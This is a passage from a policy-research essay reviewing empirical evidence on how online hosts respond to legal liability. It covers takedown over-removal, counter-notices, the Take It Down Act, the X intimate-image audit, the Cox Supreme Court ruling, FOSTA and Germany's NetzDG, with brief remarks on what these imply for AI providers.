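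Test notices provide more direct evidence. In 2004, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a famous nineteenth-century text with ten internet providers and noted on the page that its copyright had expired. It then demanded the text's removal on behalf of an invented copyright owner, and seven of the ten providers took it down. Researchers at Oxford ran a similar test with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked the sender for the formal statements that US law requires, including one under penalty of perjury. In India, Rishabh Dara sent several companies increasingly unreasonable demands, and some removed material he had not complained about.

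The researchers in these experiments knew the material was lawful, so any removal was wrongful. But the experiments involved few companies, and some are more than twenty years old. They also didn't measure how often real senders make baseless complaints. The share of notices that lead to wrongful removals is roughly the share that are baseless multiplied by the share of baseless notices that hosts obey. If 5% are baseless, as in the Israeli copyright requests, and hosts obey 70% of those, as in the Dutch test, 3.5% of notices lead to wrongful removals. If 28.4% are baseless and hosts obey the same 70%, the figure is about 20%. These estimates are crude because they combine data from different countries and decades, but they show how wide the plausible range is.

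A few studies looked at both the notices and the response. In 2006, Urban and Laura Quilter reviewed copyright complaints that Google had received since 2002. According to the Stanford list, their data covered complaints that Google had agreed to act on, and 31% of these raised serious questions about the legal claim. This figure is closer to a rate of wrongful removal, although a questionable claim can still be valid.

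Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, report that Google removed 58.8% of the disputed links in a set where about 70% of the notices were questionable. They take this as evidence that hosts don't sort good notices from bad ones. The figures are weaker evidence than they suggest, because Google refused about 41% of the requests and may have refused mainly bad ones. Still, only about 30 in every 100 requests raised no questions, so if both figures describe the same requests, at least 29 of the 59 that Google granted were questionable.

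In *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, a review for the copyright research centre CREATe, Erickson and Kretschmer (2019) examined studies published between 1998 and 2018 and concluded that the potential for abuse was real but probably overstated. Finding infringements and sending notices costs money, so copyright owners mostly pursue plain piracy and tolerate much of what users do with their work. This would explain why so many of the Israeli requests were justified. It is less reassuring for people who face a complaint from a business rival or a critic with a grudge, because these senders' motives have little to do with lost sales.

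Most of the researchers who found over-removal were academics or campaigners with an interest in free expression, as the Stanford list acknowledges. Fewer studies examine the opposite mistake, in which hosts ignore valid complaints. In 2019, Husovec himself admitted on the legal blog Balkinization that academics could not yet say how large the problem was overall. There is good evidence that hosts remove some lawful material because of legal risk, especially in doubtful cases, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

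There is even less evidence on over-removal outside copyright, although the penalties can be larger. Under Germany's NetzDG, a law on illegal online content, hosts faced fines of up to €50 million, and EU rules require hosts to remove terrorist content within an hour or risk fines of up to 4% of global turnover. Fiala and Husovec call the evidence on over-removal of hate speech only anecdotal.

### Do appeals correct the mistakes?

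Over-removal would be a temporary nuisance if wrongly accused users could easily get their material restored. Section 512 lets users contest a removal by sending a counter-notice. Several copyright owners told Urban and colleagues that this was a meaningful safeguard, but hosts mostly thought it was useless.

Users almost never send counter-notices. Only one of the companies and copyright owners interviewed saw more than a handful a year, and many hosts received none. *Facts and Where to Find Them* cites figures from the Motion Picture Association of America that show eight counter-notices for 25,235,151 web addresses reported by the association's members. If 1% of those reports had been wrong, there would have been about 250,000 mistakes but only eight counter-notices. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the accused were probably pirates with no defence, and search engines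 don't have to offer counter-notices. But other companies' reports also typically show counter-notice rates well below 1%.

The counter-notice procedure discourages users from challenging removals. A user who sends a counter-notice must give the accuser a name and address, and risks being sued by a company with far better lawyers. One host described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed copyright complaints to find out where their former wives lived. The material also stays down for at least ten business days, which can make a successful challenge pointless. During the 2008 US presidential election, YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign videos after copyright complaints.

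Some counter-notices come from people the procedure was not meant to protect. One copyright owner had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from the owner's administrative errors. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites, whose operators knew that the owner would not sue them in those countries.

People may be more willing to complain when they face less legal risk. In a survey by Jon Penney of 1,296 people, only 34% said they would challenge a mistaken removal after a copyright-style legal complaint. Women were less willing than men. In a French government survey of people whose uploads had been blocked by a platform, 58% had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges had succeeded, so about a third got their material back. The French figures cover all blocked uploads, including those stopped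 by a host's own filter, so they do not measure wrongful removals after notices.

Anthropic received roughly one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026, based on its published figures. That is many times the usual rate of counter-notices, as one would expect when users can appeal without risking a copyright lawsuit.

### What happens if wrongful removal has a price?

Fiala and Husovec tested a different remedy, an independent dispute procedure in which the host pays when it loses. They ran a laboratory experiment at Tilburg University in the Netherlands with 148 social science students. In each pair, one student played the host and the other played a creator whose content had drawn a complaint. The instructions did not mention the internet or copyright. The host had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, and half of the mazes did. Answering "yes" meant removing the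 content and "no" meant keeping it. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze.

The payments reproduced the asymmetry. Both players started each round with 10 tokens, and the creator lost 4 if the host removed the content. Each time the host wrongly kept content, its risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. With roughly 50 tokens at stake, each such mistake cost the host about 5 tokens on average, so a host that had no idea whether the maze had a solution lost an average of about 2.5 tokens by keeping the content.

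Removing the content was much cheaper, costing the host at most 0.25 tokens on average even if the creator always objected. An objection cost the creator 2 tokens and had only a 25% chance of getting through. If it did, the host lost 1 token unless it changed its mind.

The students learned to remove more as they played. In the first 15 rounds, hosts got 28% of their decisions wrong, and 59% of those mistakes were wrongful removals. In the last 15 rounds, hosts still playing under the same rules got 42% wrong, and 72% of those mistakes were wrongful removals. They became less accurate with practice, probably because studying the maze was hardly worth the effort when removal was almost free.

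For about half the students, the researchers added the dispute procedure in the second part of the experiment. A creator whose objection failed could pay 5 tokens for a ruling. If the creator won, the host's decision was reversed and the creator received 8 tokens in compensation. The table compares the last 15 rounds with and without this option.

| Result | Without dispute procedure | With dispute procedure |
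|---|---|---|
| Initial decisions that wrongly removed content | 30% | 19% |
| Initial decisions that wrongly kept content | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that the creator contested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Host's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Hosts removed less of the lawful content, but they also kept more content that they should have removed, although this increase could have been due to chance. The total number of initial mistakes did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Correct first decisions rose from 61% to 74% on easy mazes but did not increase on difficult ones. Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from creators using the procedure. They asked for a ruling in 90 of 97 opportunities and won 58 times.

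The researchers programmed the dispute body never to make a mistake, so the rise to 75% is a best case. The 42% error rate can't be applied to real hosts, because it comes from students solving mazes in 15 seconds, not professional moderators. The experiment also left out the users that real hosts may lose when they remove too much. It does show that people tend to remove material when the payments favour removal, and that making the loser pay encourages the other side to object. The second effect matters more in difficult cases, because a fine can't make a host notice something it doesn't have time to work out.

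The size of the payment would have to be set carefully, because if losing a dispute cost a host more than ignoring a valid complaint, the host would have reason to keep harmful material up. The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Services Act included a similar scheme, in which certified bodies would settle disputes and platforms that lost would reimburse the user's costs.

### The Take It Down Act

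By contrast, the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes removal even safer for the host. It covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms had a year to set up a system for removal requests. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

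A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith the image was shared without consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. It warns that platforms risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the Act also protects a platform that removes an image in good faith because it appears to be covered, even if the image turns out to be lawful. A platform that refuses a request because it believes the image is lawful gets no such protection, and an earlier National Law Review article suggests that platforms may therefore want to remove early. If a platform thinks there is a 2% chance that a request is valid, refusing it has an expected cost of up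 to about $1,060 in penalties, while removing the image in good faith carries almost no legal risk.

Moderators may also be in doubt more often here than in copyright cases, because they can often recognise a pirated film but can't tell from a photograph whether its subject consented. Suppose a rival impersonates an adult performer and asks a platform to remove pictures she published herself. The moderator has two days to find out whether the request is genuine, and deleting the pictures is the safer choice. Critics also fear that satire, art, journalism and political commentary could be removed.

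Over-removal may still be justified for intimate images. A wrongly deleted picture can be restored, although its owner may lose income in the meantime, whereas an intimate image that stays online for another week may spread too widely to be removed. The law can reasonably favour removal when wrongly leaving an image up does so much more harm than wrongly deleting one. That argument is much weaker for a disputed film review or a parody, so the Act is a poor model for complaints in general.

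The Act's effect on AI providers is less certain. It is aimed mainly at services that carry users' content, and the National Law Review's analysis lists whether it covers AI tools that produce images without hosting them as an open question. The FTC appears to read the Act broadly. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from NCOSE, an American campaign group against sexual exploitation, reports that the agency warned 12 companies offering "nudifying" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law. These tools turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

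Early information about the Act mostly concerns preparation and enforcement. The FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, shortly before the deadline, and Meta told the news site Indicator that it had already complied for several months (*Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*). No public figures seem to exist yet for how many requests platforms received in the first months, how many they refused or how many lawful images they removed. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish these figures, but Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged them to do so voluntarily.

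The FTC collects complaints through a dedicated website, and in September 2026 the agency was still encouraging victims to use the site (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). But the site is for reporting platforms that fail to remove images or have no process for requests. Someone whose lawful picture was removed would not show up in those complaints, so the agency could not learn about over-removal from them, however many it received.

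## Do safe harbours lead hosts to do the minimum or avoid looking?

Safe harbours can also lead hosts to do too little. In minimal compliance, a host does what its safe harbour requires and nothing more, even where more would prevent harm cheaply. In avoidance of knowledge, a host takes steps not to learn about harm, because learning would oblige it to act. Neither host searches for harm, so the lack of a search doesn't show which is happening. A host may also decide not to search because searching costs money, regardless of the law.

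A host that does the minimum and a host that avoids looking would respond differently to information they didn't have to search for. Suppose a security researcher offers a forum a list of 500 posts selling stolen passwords. A host doing the minimum would probably accept the list and delete the posts, which takes a few minutes. A host avoiding knowledge would refuse the list or tell its staff not to open it. Unread reports would therefore be evidence of avoidance, as would switching off a search tool once it starts finding misuse. If a host instead treats the same material differently depending on whether the law backs the complaint, that would suggest minimal compliance.

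### One image, two complaint forms

Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on X, formerly Twitter, in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They used AI to generate five nude photographs of women who do not exist, and checked with facial-recognition and reverse-image searches that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, then posed as the women and reported all 50 posts. For five of the accounts, they used X's copyright form and wrote that they owned the copyright to the photo. For the other five, they used the form for non-consensual nudity and wrote "This is a photo of me". Both messages said the sender did not consent to the posting and asked X to remove the image immediately.

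| Result after 21 days | Copyright form | Nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X's policy was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity. In three weeks, X neither answered the nudity reports nor notified the accounts.

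The legal stakes explain this contrast well. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its safe harbour, while Section 230 protected X if it ignored a report about nudity. X had received the information in both cases, so this is evidence of minimal compliance rather than of avoiding knowledge. A preliminary test also suggests minimal compliance. Software can easily find exact copies of an image, but when the researchers reported one copy for copyright infringement, X removed only that copy. It left an identical one online, even if the same account had posted both.

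In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li Qiwei, the lead author, concludes, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit also supports a more critical view of legal pressure, since X deleted 25 images in response to copyright claims from people who did not exist.

The experiment used only 50 posts, and the effective sample was probably smaller. X removed all the reported copies of each image within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may amount to about five decisions. The 25 failures could have a single cause, such as a queue that nobody was reading. The posts averaged about eight views, so a host that deals with popular posts first might have left them until last. However, the posts that X removed had no more views than the ones it kept.

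The two forms also differed in ways other than their legal force. The copyright form required a street address and a formal legal statement, and X had rejected a shorter notice in the preliminary tests. A moderator handling a nudity report has to decide whether the sender is the woman in the picture and whether she agreed to its publication, which is harder on a site that allows consensual nudity. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of these decisions. But a host struggling with hard cases would presumably have removed a few images or asked for more information.

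The audit covered only X, and it predates the Take It Down Act, which now gives nudity reports legal force. Repeating it would be a good test of the Act. In May 2026, Indicator checked whether 16 apps and platforms had a reporting form, but that is much less informative, because X had a form throughout the audit.

Copyright is still not a good remedy for victims. A victim usually owns the copyright only if she took the picture herself, and X gives the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues argue in *A Law of One's Own* (2024) that the copyright procedure works badly for intimate images because Congress designed it for copyright holders.

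### Hate speech that breaks the host's own rules

A much larger study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), examined what a host removes when it faces little legal pressure. It sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers judged whether each tweet broke Twitter's own rules on hate speech. About 0.29% did, which implies roughly 225,000 new hateful tweets a day in those languages.

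Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% includes tweets that users deleted themselves, so it overstates Twitter's efforts. Account suspensions, which only Twitter could impose, accounted for 8.6%. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and widely seen ones were, if anything, less likely to.

The researchers also estimated what better enforcement would cost. No classifier they tested could reliably separate hate speech from offensive language, but the classifiers ranked tweets well enough that about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Human reviewers could therefore start with the highest-scoring tweets. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this method would have cut users' exposure to hateful tweets by about a quarter. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have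 cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Doing so in all eight languages would have cost about $400 million, or 7.9% of revenue. These estimates assume prompt review and a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. The researchers regard them as upper bounds because they assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use.

Twitter could clearly have afforded more moderation for English alone, but that doesn't show it was in the company's interest. The same reduction in German would have cost about $21 million, against a maximum fine of €50 million under NetzDG. Tonneau and colleagues infer that fines of this size already make moderation the rational choice, depending on enforcement. A company that cared only about money would spend $21 million to avoid the maximum fine if it thought it had at least a 40% chance of receiving it. The German authorities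 actually fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints, and Telegram about €5 million for lacking a complaints channel and a legal representative. Fines like these gave hosts a stronger incentive to meet administrative requirements than to moderate well.

Twitter removed no more hateful tweets in German than in languages not covered by a law like Germany's NetzDG. This is only rough evidence of minimal compliance, because the tweets broke Twitter's rules but were not necessarily illegal in Germany. The law's deadlines also started only when someone complained, so Twitter could have left an unreported illegal tweet online for five months without missing one. The researchers could see whether a tweet was gone, but not whether anyone had reported it.

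Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month into the five-month period, which could have affected the results. The researchers attribute most of the inaction to the previous management, because its moderation team stayed for roughly the first month and did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent tweets.

### Fast after a notice, slow before one

If hosts do only what a notice-based rule requires, they should act quickly once someone complains and slowly before that. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, found roughly this pattern. They used a public database in which the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions. For each item that a platform removed as illegal in 2024, they measured the time between posting and removal.

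| Platform | Removals studied | Estimated average delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

Most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay in acting on material comes before anyone has detected or reported it.

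They also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When the average delay before removal was nine hours or less, removal eliminated at least 95% of the illegal material in users' feeds. With an average delay of one day, it reduced users' views of that material by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made almost no difference. The simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, so the exact thresholds matter less than how quickly the benefit declines.

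The long delays do not prove that hosts could have acted sooner. About 92% of the YouTube cases concerned copyright, and an owner may not object to a video until years after someone uploads it. The study also left out decisions that platforms classified as breaches of their own terms. These make up more than 99% of the database, partly because classifying decisions this way spares platforms a legal assessment. If platforms catch obvious cases quickly under their own terms, the remaining cases will have longer delays than moderated content as a whole.

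The pattern is still a warning about using notice-based rules for chatbots, since nobody may ever complain about most of their misuse.

### What courts have required providers to know

Under the copyright safe harbour in section 512, a host could know that its site contained a great deal of pirated video and keep its protection, as long as it did not know which videos were pirated. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted this safe harbour in 2012, in the media company Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube over copyrighted material that users had uploaded. As the law professor Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, courts have read both actual knowledge and red flag knowledge as awareness of *specific* infringing material. If general awareness were enough to remove protection, hosts would have to search for the specific files,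 but section 512(m) does not require them to monitor.

The doctrine of wilful blindness closes only part of this gap. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court held that neither carelessness nor recklessness amounts to wilful blindness. A host that cancels a search the day before the results arrive might count as wilfully blind, but one that never considered searching probably would not. The *Viacom* rule therefore gives hosts a reason to avoid detailed knowledge, although this does not show that YouTube or any other host acted on it.

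Cox, an American internet access provider with about six million subscribers, received plenty of specific information. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), the Fourth Circuit appeals court decided that Cox had lost its safe harbour because it had not reasonably carried out a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts. The court also held that a company could be liable for supplying a product while knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe copyright, and it applied this rule to Cox again in 2024.

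In the later case, Sony and other music companies sued Cox over infringement that took place in 2013 and 2014. A company working for them had sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, each linking infringement to a particular subscriber's internet address. Cox sent warnings and temporarily suspended accounts, and a subscriber faced termination only after 13 notices. During that period, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited messages in which Cox employees resisted acting on the notices because they wanted to keep the subscribers' payments. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement it was told about.

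According to Sony's evidence, Cox knew about infringement and kept serving the customers responsible, which differs from avoiding knowledge. This isn't quite minimal compliance either, since the court in *BMG* had found that Cox did less than the safe harbour required. A jury ordered Cox to pay Sony $1 billion. The appeals court upheld the finding of contributory infringement (liability for helping someone else infringe) but ordered a new trial on the amount.

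In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices decided that Cox was not liable. Seven joined an opinion that replaced the knowledge rule with a requirement of intent. A provider is now liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its customers to infringe, not merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, for example by advertising its service for that purpose, or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

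### What the Cox ruling does to the incentive to monitor

The ruling makes it safer to look for copyright infringement. If knowing about infringement no longer leads to liability, searching no longer carries a penalty like the $100 one in the earlier phishing example, so the ruling has the same effect as a Good Samaritan clause.

But the ruling also makes it safer to ignore what the search finds. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, wrote that under the majority's rule an internet provider can sell a connection to a customer who says a competitor cut him off after years of piracy, without risking liability. She thought the decision made the safe harbour obsolete for internet access providers, since they no longer need protection from a claim that almost nobody can win. Cox's lawyer had conceded as much at the hearing. The majority answered that the safe harbour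 only creates a defence and never made anyone liable.

How far this reaches beyond internet access is less certain. Ochoa points out that Cox stores no files and so has nothing to take down, whereas a host can delete what a notice identifies. He also criticises the majority for relying on a case about video recorders, because their maker had no contact with buyers after the sale, while a service has a continuing relationship with its users. However, the majority's rule applies to any "provider of a service". The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects it to make claims over users' infringement harder to win against online platforms generally, including AI companies.

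Hosts still have reasons to keep complying. The Supreme Court did not review vicarious liability, which applies, even without knowledge, when a company profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026), expects most providers to keep following section 512 for extra protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate whether they do. If hosts began to ignore copyright notices after March 2026, that would be strong evidence that they had been doing only the minimum before.

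The decision is also limited to copyright, so a provider worried about claims over fraud or violence gains little from it and may still prefer not to know about misuse.

### Why large hosts search anyway

Some large hosts search far more than the law requires. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with reference files from copyright owners. Social media companies have adopted StopNCII, which uses hash-matching to block known intimate images, and many scan for CSAM. These systems suggest that knowledge-based safe harbours don't generally lead hosts to avoid looking.

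But the number of detections is a poor measure of this effort, because a host can remove millions of harmful posts and still miss the great majority. In its last transparency report before its sale, Twitter presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most, yet Tonneau and colleagues found that most hateful tweets stayed up. Automated detections reported under the Digital Services Act also don't show how much harmful material the software missed.

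Licensing explains well why YouTube uses Content ID to look for copyrighted material. A copyright owner whose film appears in someone else's video can leave the video up and collect advertising revenue from it. YouTube keeps the video and its viewers, and the owner has a reason to cooperate instead of suing. Detection therefore has a large commercial benefit, which can outweigh the legal risk of knowing about more infringement. This explanation does not extend to most other harms. When an AI provider catches someone writing phishing emails, for example, the intended victims have nothing to license and the provider has no revenue to share with them.

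Pressure from users may explain why hosts search for some harms and neglect others. Tonneau and colleagues compared Twitter's removal of different kinds of tweets, controlling for other characteristics of the tweets and their authors. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, but hate speech was only about as likely to disappear as neutral tweets. Section 230 protected Twitter from most civil claims over all three, so legal duty doesn't obviously explain the difference. Scams drive users away, whereas divisive posts often keep them reading and replying. Scams may also be easier to recognise than hate speech, which even the trained annotators often disagreed about. Pressure from advertisers explains the results less well, because companies that dislike seeing their brands beside hateful posts should have pushed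 Twitter to remove more of them, particularly the popular ones.

Legal pressure can encourage hosts to search even when they have no duty to. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court treated two companies' failure to develop filters as evidence that they wanted users to infringe copyright. People used the companies' software mainly to share pirated files. The lack of filters would not have been enough without other evidence, such as the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service. In 2001, an appeals court had said that Napster could be vicariously liable for failing to use its ability to police its system. A host with a working filter could answer both arguments, so hosts facing copyright claims had a reason to build one.

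Licensing and legal pressure each gave YouTube a reason to build Content ID, so its existence doesn't show which matters more. The *Cox* ruling may help to distinguish them, because it weakens the legal threat to ordinary hosts without affecting advertising revenue. If YouTube keeps investing in Content ID at the same rate, licensing is probably the stronger motive.

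## What happened when immunity was narrowed?

In April 2018, Congress cut back Section 230 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. Supporters hoped that websites carrying adverts for commercial sex would monitor the adverts more carefully if the sites could be sued or prosecuted. Three months earlier, Germany began threatening social networks with large fines for leaving illegal posts online. Researchers have compared outcomes before and after both changes, but other events in the same period make the results harder to interpret.

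### Closing a section instead of searching it

FOSTA ended Section 230's protection for sites that knowingly assist, facilitate or support sex trafficking, which in US law means commercial sex involving force, fraud, coercion or anyone under 18. It also made running a website with the intent to promote prostitution a federal crime. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if its operator recklessly disregards the site's contribution to trafficking.

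The Senate passed the bill on 21 March 2018. Two days later, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its US personals section, where most adverts were for commercial sex. If Craigslist had instead hired people to look for trafficking, they might have found little. Justice Department officials said that adverts rarely, if ever, indicate trafficking, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A company whose reviewers can't tell which adverts involve trafficking still faces most of the risk, which it can remove by closing the section.

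AI providers could respond to liability in the same way. A provider that could be sued for knowingly helping hackers might refuse all questions about computer security, including those from people who defend networks. Misuse of its service would fall, but the provider would not have detected any hackers.

Backpage, the largest site for these adverts, closed because federal authorities seized it on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law. They had charged its founders with money laundering. GAO concluded that nobody can say which of the two events caused the later changes in the market. Backpage had also screened its adverts, but in a way that concealed evidence of child trafficking. A Senate investigation found that it deleted words such as "teen" and "amber alert" before publishing them, as Zeng, Chen and colleagues recount in *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*.

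Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the new crime. By March 2021, they had brought one case for the aggravated offence, against the owner of cityxguide.com. An earlier charge for the basic offence had ended in acquittal. One person had sued for damages under the same section, and the court dismissed the case. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that racketeering and money laundering charges already worked well. These figures leave out lawsuits under other laws that Section 230 would previously have blocked. Still, the threat of liability was enough to make Craigslist close its personals section before anyone could have enforced FOSTA.

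### Where the adverts went

Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, examined the effects of losing Backpage and Craigslist in 153 US cities. If the closures affected crime, it should have changed most in the cities where people had used the two sites most. They first tested this method on adverts. Seven months after the closures, each advert lost from Backpage or Craigslist had led to about 0.73 extra adverts on other sites. More than three quarters of the increase was on sites outside the United States, and some American sites moved their registration abroad.

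The table shows the estimated effects on crime. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −26% to +41% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −19% to +25% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −3% to +8% |

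Zeng and colleagues call these results precisely estimated and conclude that the closures had no effect. That conclusion is reasonable for rape, but the ranges for trafficking and homicide are too wide to support it. An earlier study found that Craigslist's erotic services section reduced female homicides by 10–17%, probably because sex workers could screen clients and work indoors. The closures could have reversed that entire improvement without producing a statistically significant result in Zeng and colleagues' study.

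Comparing cities also can't detect effects that were the same everywhere, so the study can't show whether FOSTA made the remaining sites more careful across the whole country. It is therefore better evidence about the effects of closing two websites than about the effects of changing the law.

There is some evidence that FOSTA made trafficking harder. Zeng, Chen and colleagues studied prices on a site where customers review sex workers. After the law passed, prices for the youngest group rose by 7–17% relative to older workers' prices, which the researchers interpret as a sign that fewer minors were being sold. But the site didn't allow reviewers to list anyone as under 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor. The leading review site had also blocked American visitors, which may have changed who was writing the reviews. The paper is a preliminary draft marked as not for citation,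 so it deserves much less weight than a published study.

According to the same draft, some of the remaining advertising sites added rules against trafficking or exploiting minors. This is weak evidence of detection, since a site can publish a rule without checking whether anyone follows it.

The police probably became worse at detecting trafficking. In a 2019 document, the FBI said that its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly since Backpage closed. Agents knew the site well, and it generally answered legal requests for information, while evidence from foreign sites could take months or years to obtain. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors the trade, told GAO that the new sites may not be able to attract or afford staff capable of screening adverts. Closing a host that keeps records and answers the police can make trafficking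 harder to investigate, even if the host is complicit.

### Effects on sex workers

Surveys of sex workers suggest harms that citywide crime figures could easily miss. For *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 people who worked online and interviewed 38 who mostly worked on the street. About 72% of the online group reported greater economic instability after April 2018, and roughly a third reported more violence from clients. The street-based group noticed much less change, because few of them had regular internet access.

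Some sites that disappeared had helped sex workers check new clients or warn each other about violent ones. This over-removal was particularly damaging because the material helped protect people from the violence that FOSTA's supporters wanted to prevent.

According to a letter from US Senator Elizabeth Warren, a later survey of 440 sex workers found that almost 80% had lost an account on at least one platform, and nearly 90% of those people had lost income. CUNY SPH's *Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says* (2024) adds that people who were disabled or not white were more likely to lose income and safety. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* cites a survey by a sex workers' rights group in which 11% of participants who had never worked on the street began to do so after FOSTA.

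These surveys can't show how much of the harm FOSTA caused. Blunt and Wolf recruited their online participants through activist networks and Twitter, had no comparison group, and asked people to remember conditions 18 months earlier. Platforms and payment companies also had their own rules against sex work, so they might have closed some of the accounts anyway. But many respondents in each survey reported losing income, as one would expect after two major advertising sites closed within two weeks.

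### Germany's fines for hate speech

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, applied to social networks with more than two million users. It left their safe harbour in place but added deadlines and fines. Networks had to delete obviously illegal material within 24 hours of a complaint (Eurozine, *No freedom to hate*). Systemic failure to delete illegal content could bring a fine of up to €50 million (Counter Extremism Project, *Germany's NetzDG*, 2019).

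In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) used Google software to score how offensive readers would probably find tweets containing the word "refugee". They compared users who had posted very offensive tweets before the law with those who had not. After the fines took effect, the average score fell by 19% among the most offensive quarter of users relative to the others. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), it fell by about 5%.

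The lower scores in the 2018 study look inconsistent with the evidence that Twitter later removed no more hateful tweets in German than in other languages. But the 2018 study covered only tweets that were still online, so the lower scores may reflect deletions, more cautious users or both. If the law mainly made people more careful about what they posted, removal rates would not show it. Twitter's moderation may also have become less strict between 2018 and 2022. Neither study shows whether Twitter started to search for illegal tweets or just handled complaints faster.

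Jiménez Durán and colleagues also looked at more than 10,000 attacks and other incidents targeting refugees. They expected the law to matter most where many people followed the AfD on Facebook. Municipalities with one standard deviation more followers per resident (roughly the typical gap between a municipality and the average) had 1% fewer incidents after the law. The effect was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators. Surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. The law may therefore have made attacks harder to organise without changing how people felt about refugees.

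The 1% figure compares municipalities, so it doesn't show how many attacks the law prevented overall. For a national figure, the researchers compared Germany with a weighted combination of 21 other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year. That estimate is more useful but less certain, because anything else that changed in Germany at the same time could affect it.

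The comparison between municipalities has a similar weakness, because attacks had peaked in early 2016 and might have declined faster in places with many AfD followers even without the law. But trends in attacks were similar across municipalities before the law, and the result held after accounting for AfD votes and the number of refugees. This is the best evidence that stronger penalties for hosts can reduce offline harm, although the measured effect is small.

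### Did networks delete lawful comments?

The main objection to NetzDG was that networks would delete lawful speech to avoid fines. In *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, examined deleted comments from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Legal experts judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of these comments to be lawful, depending on the country. The group concluded that regulation could be stifling free expression.

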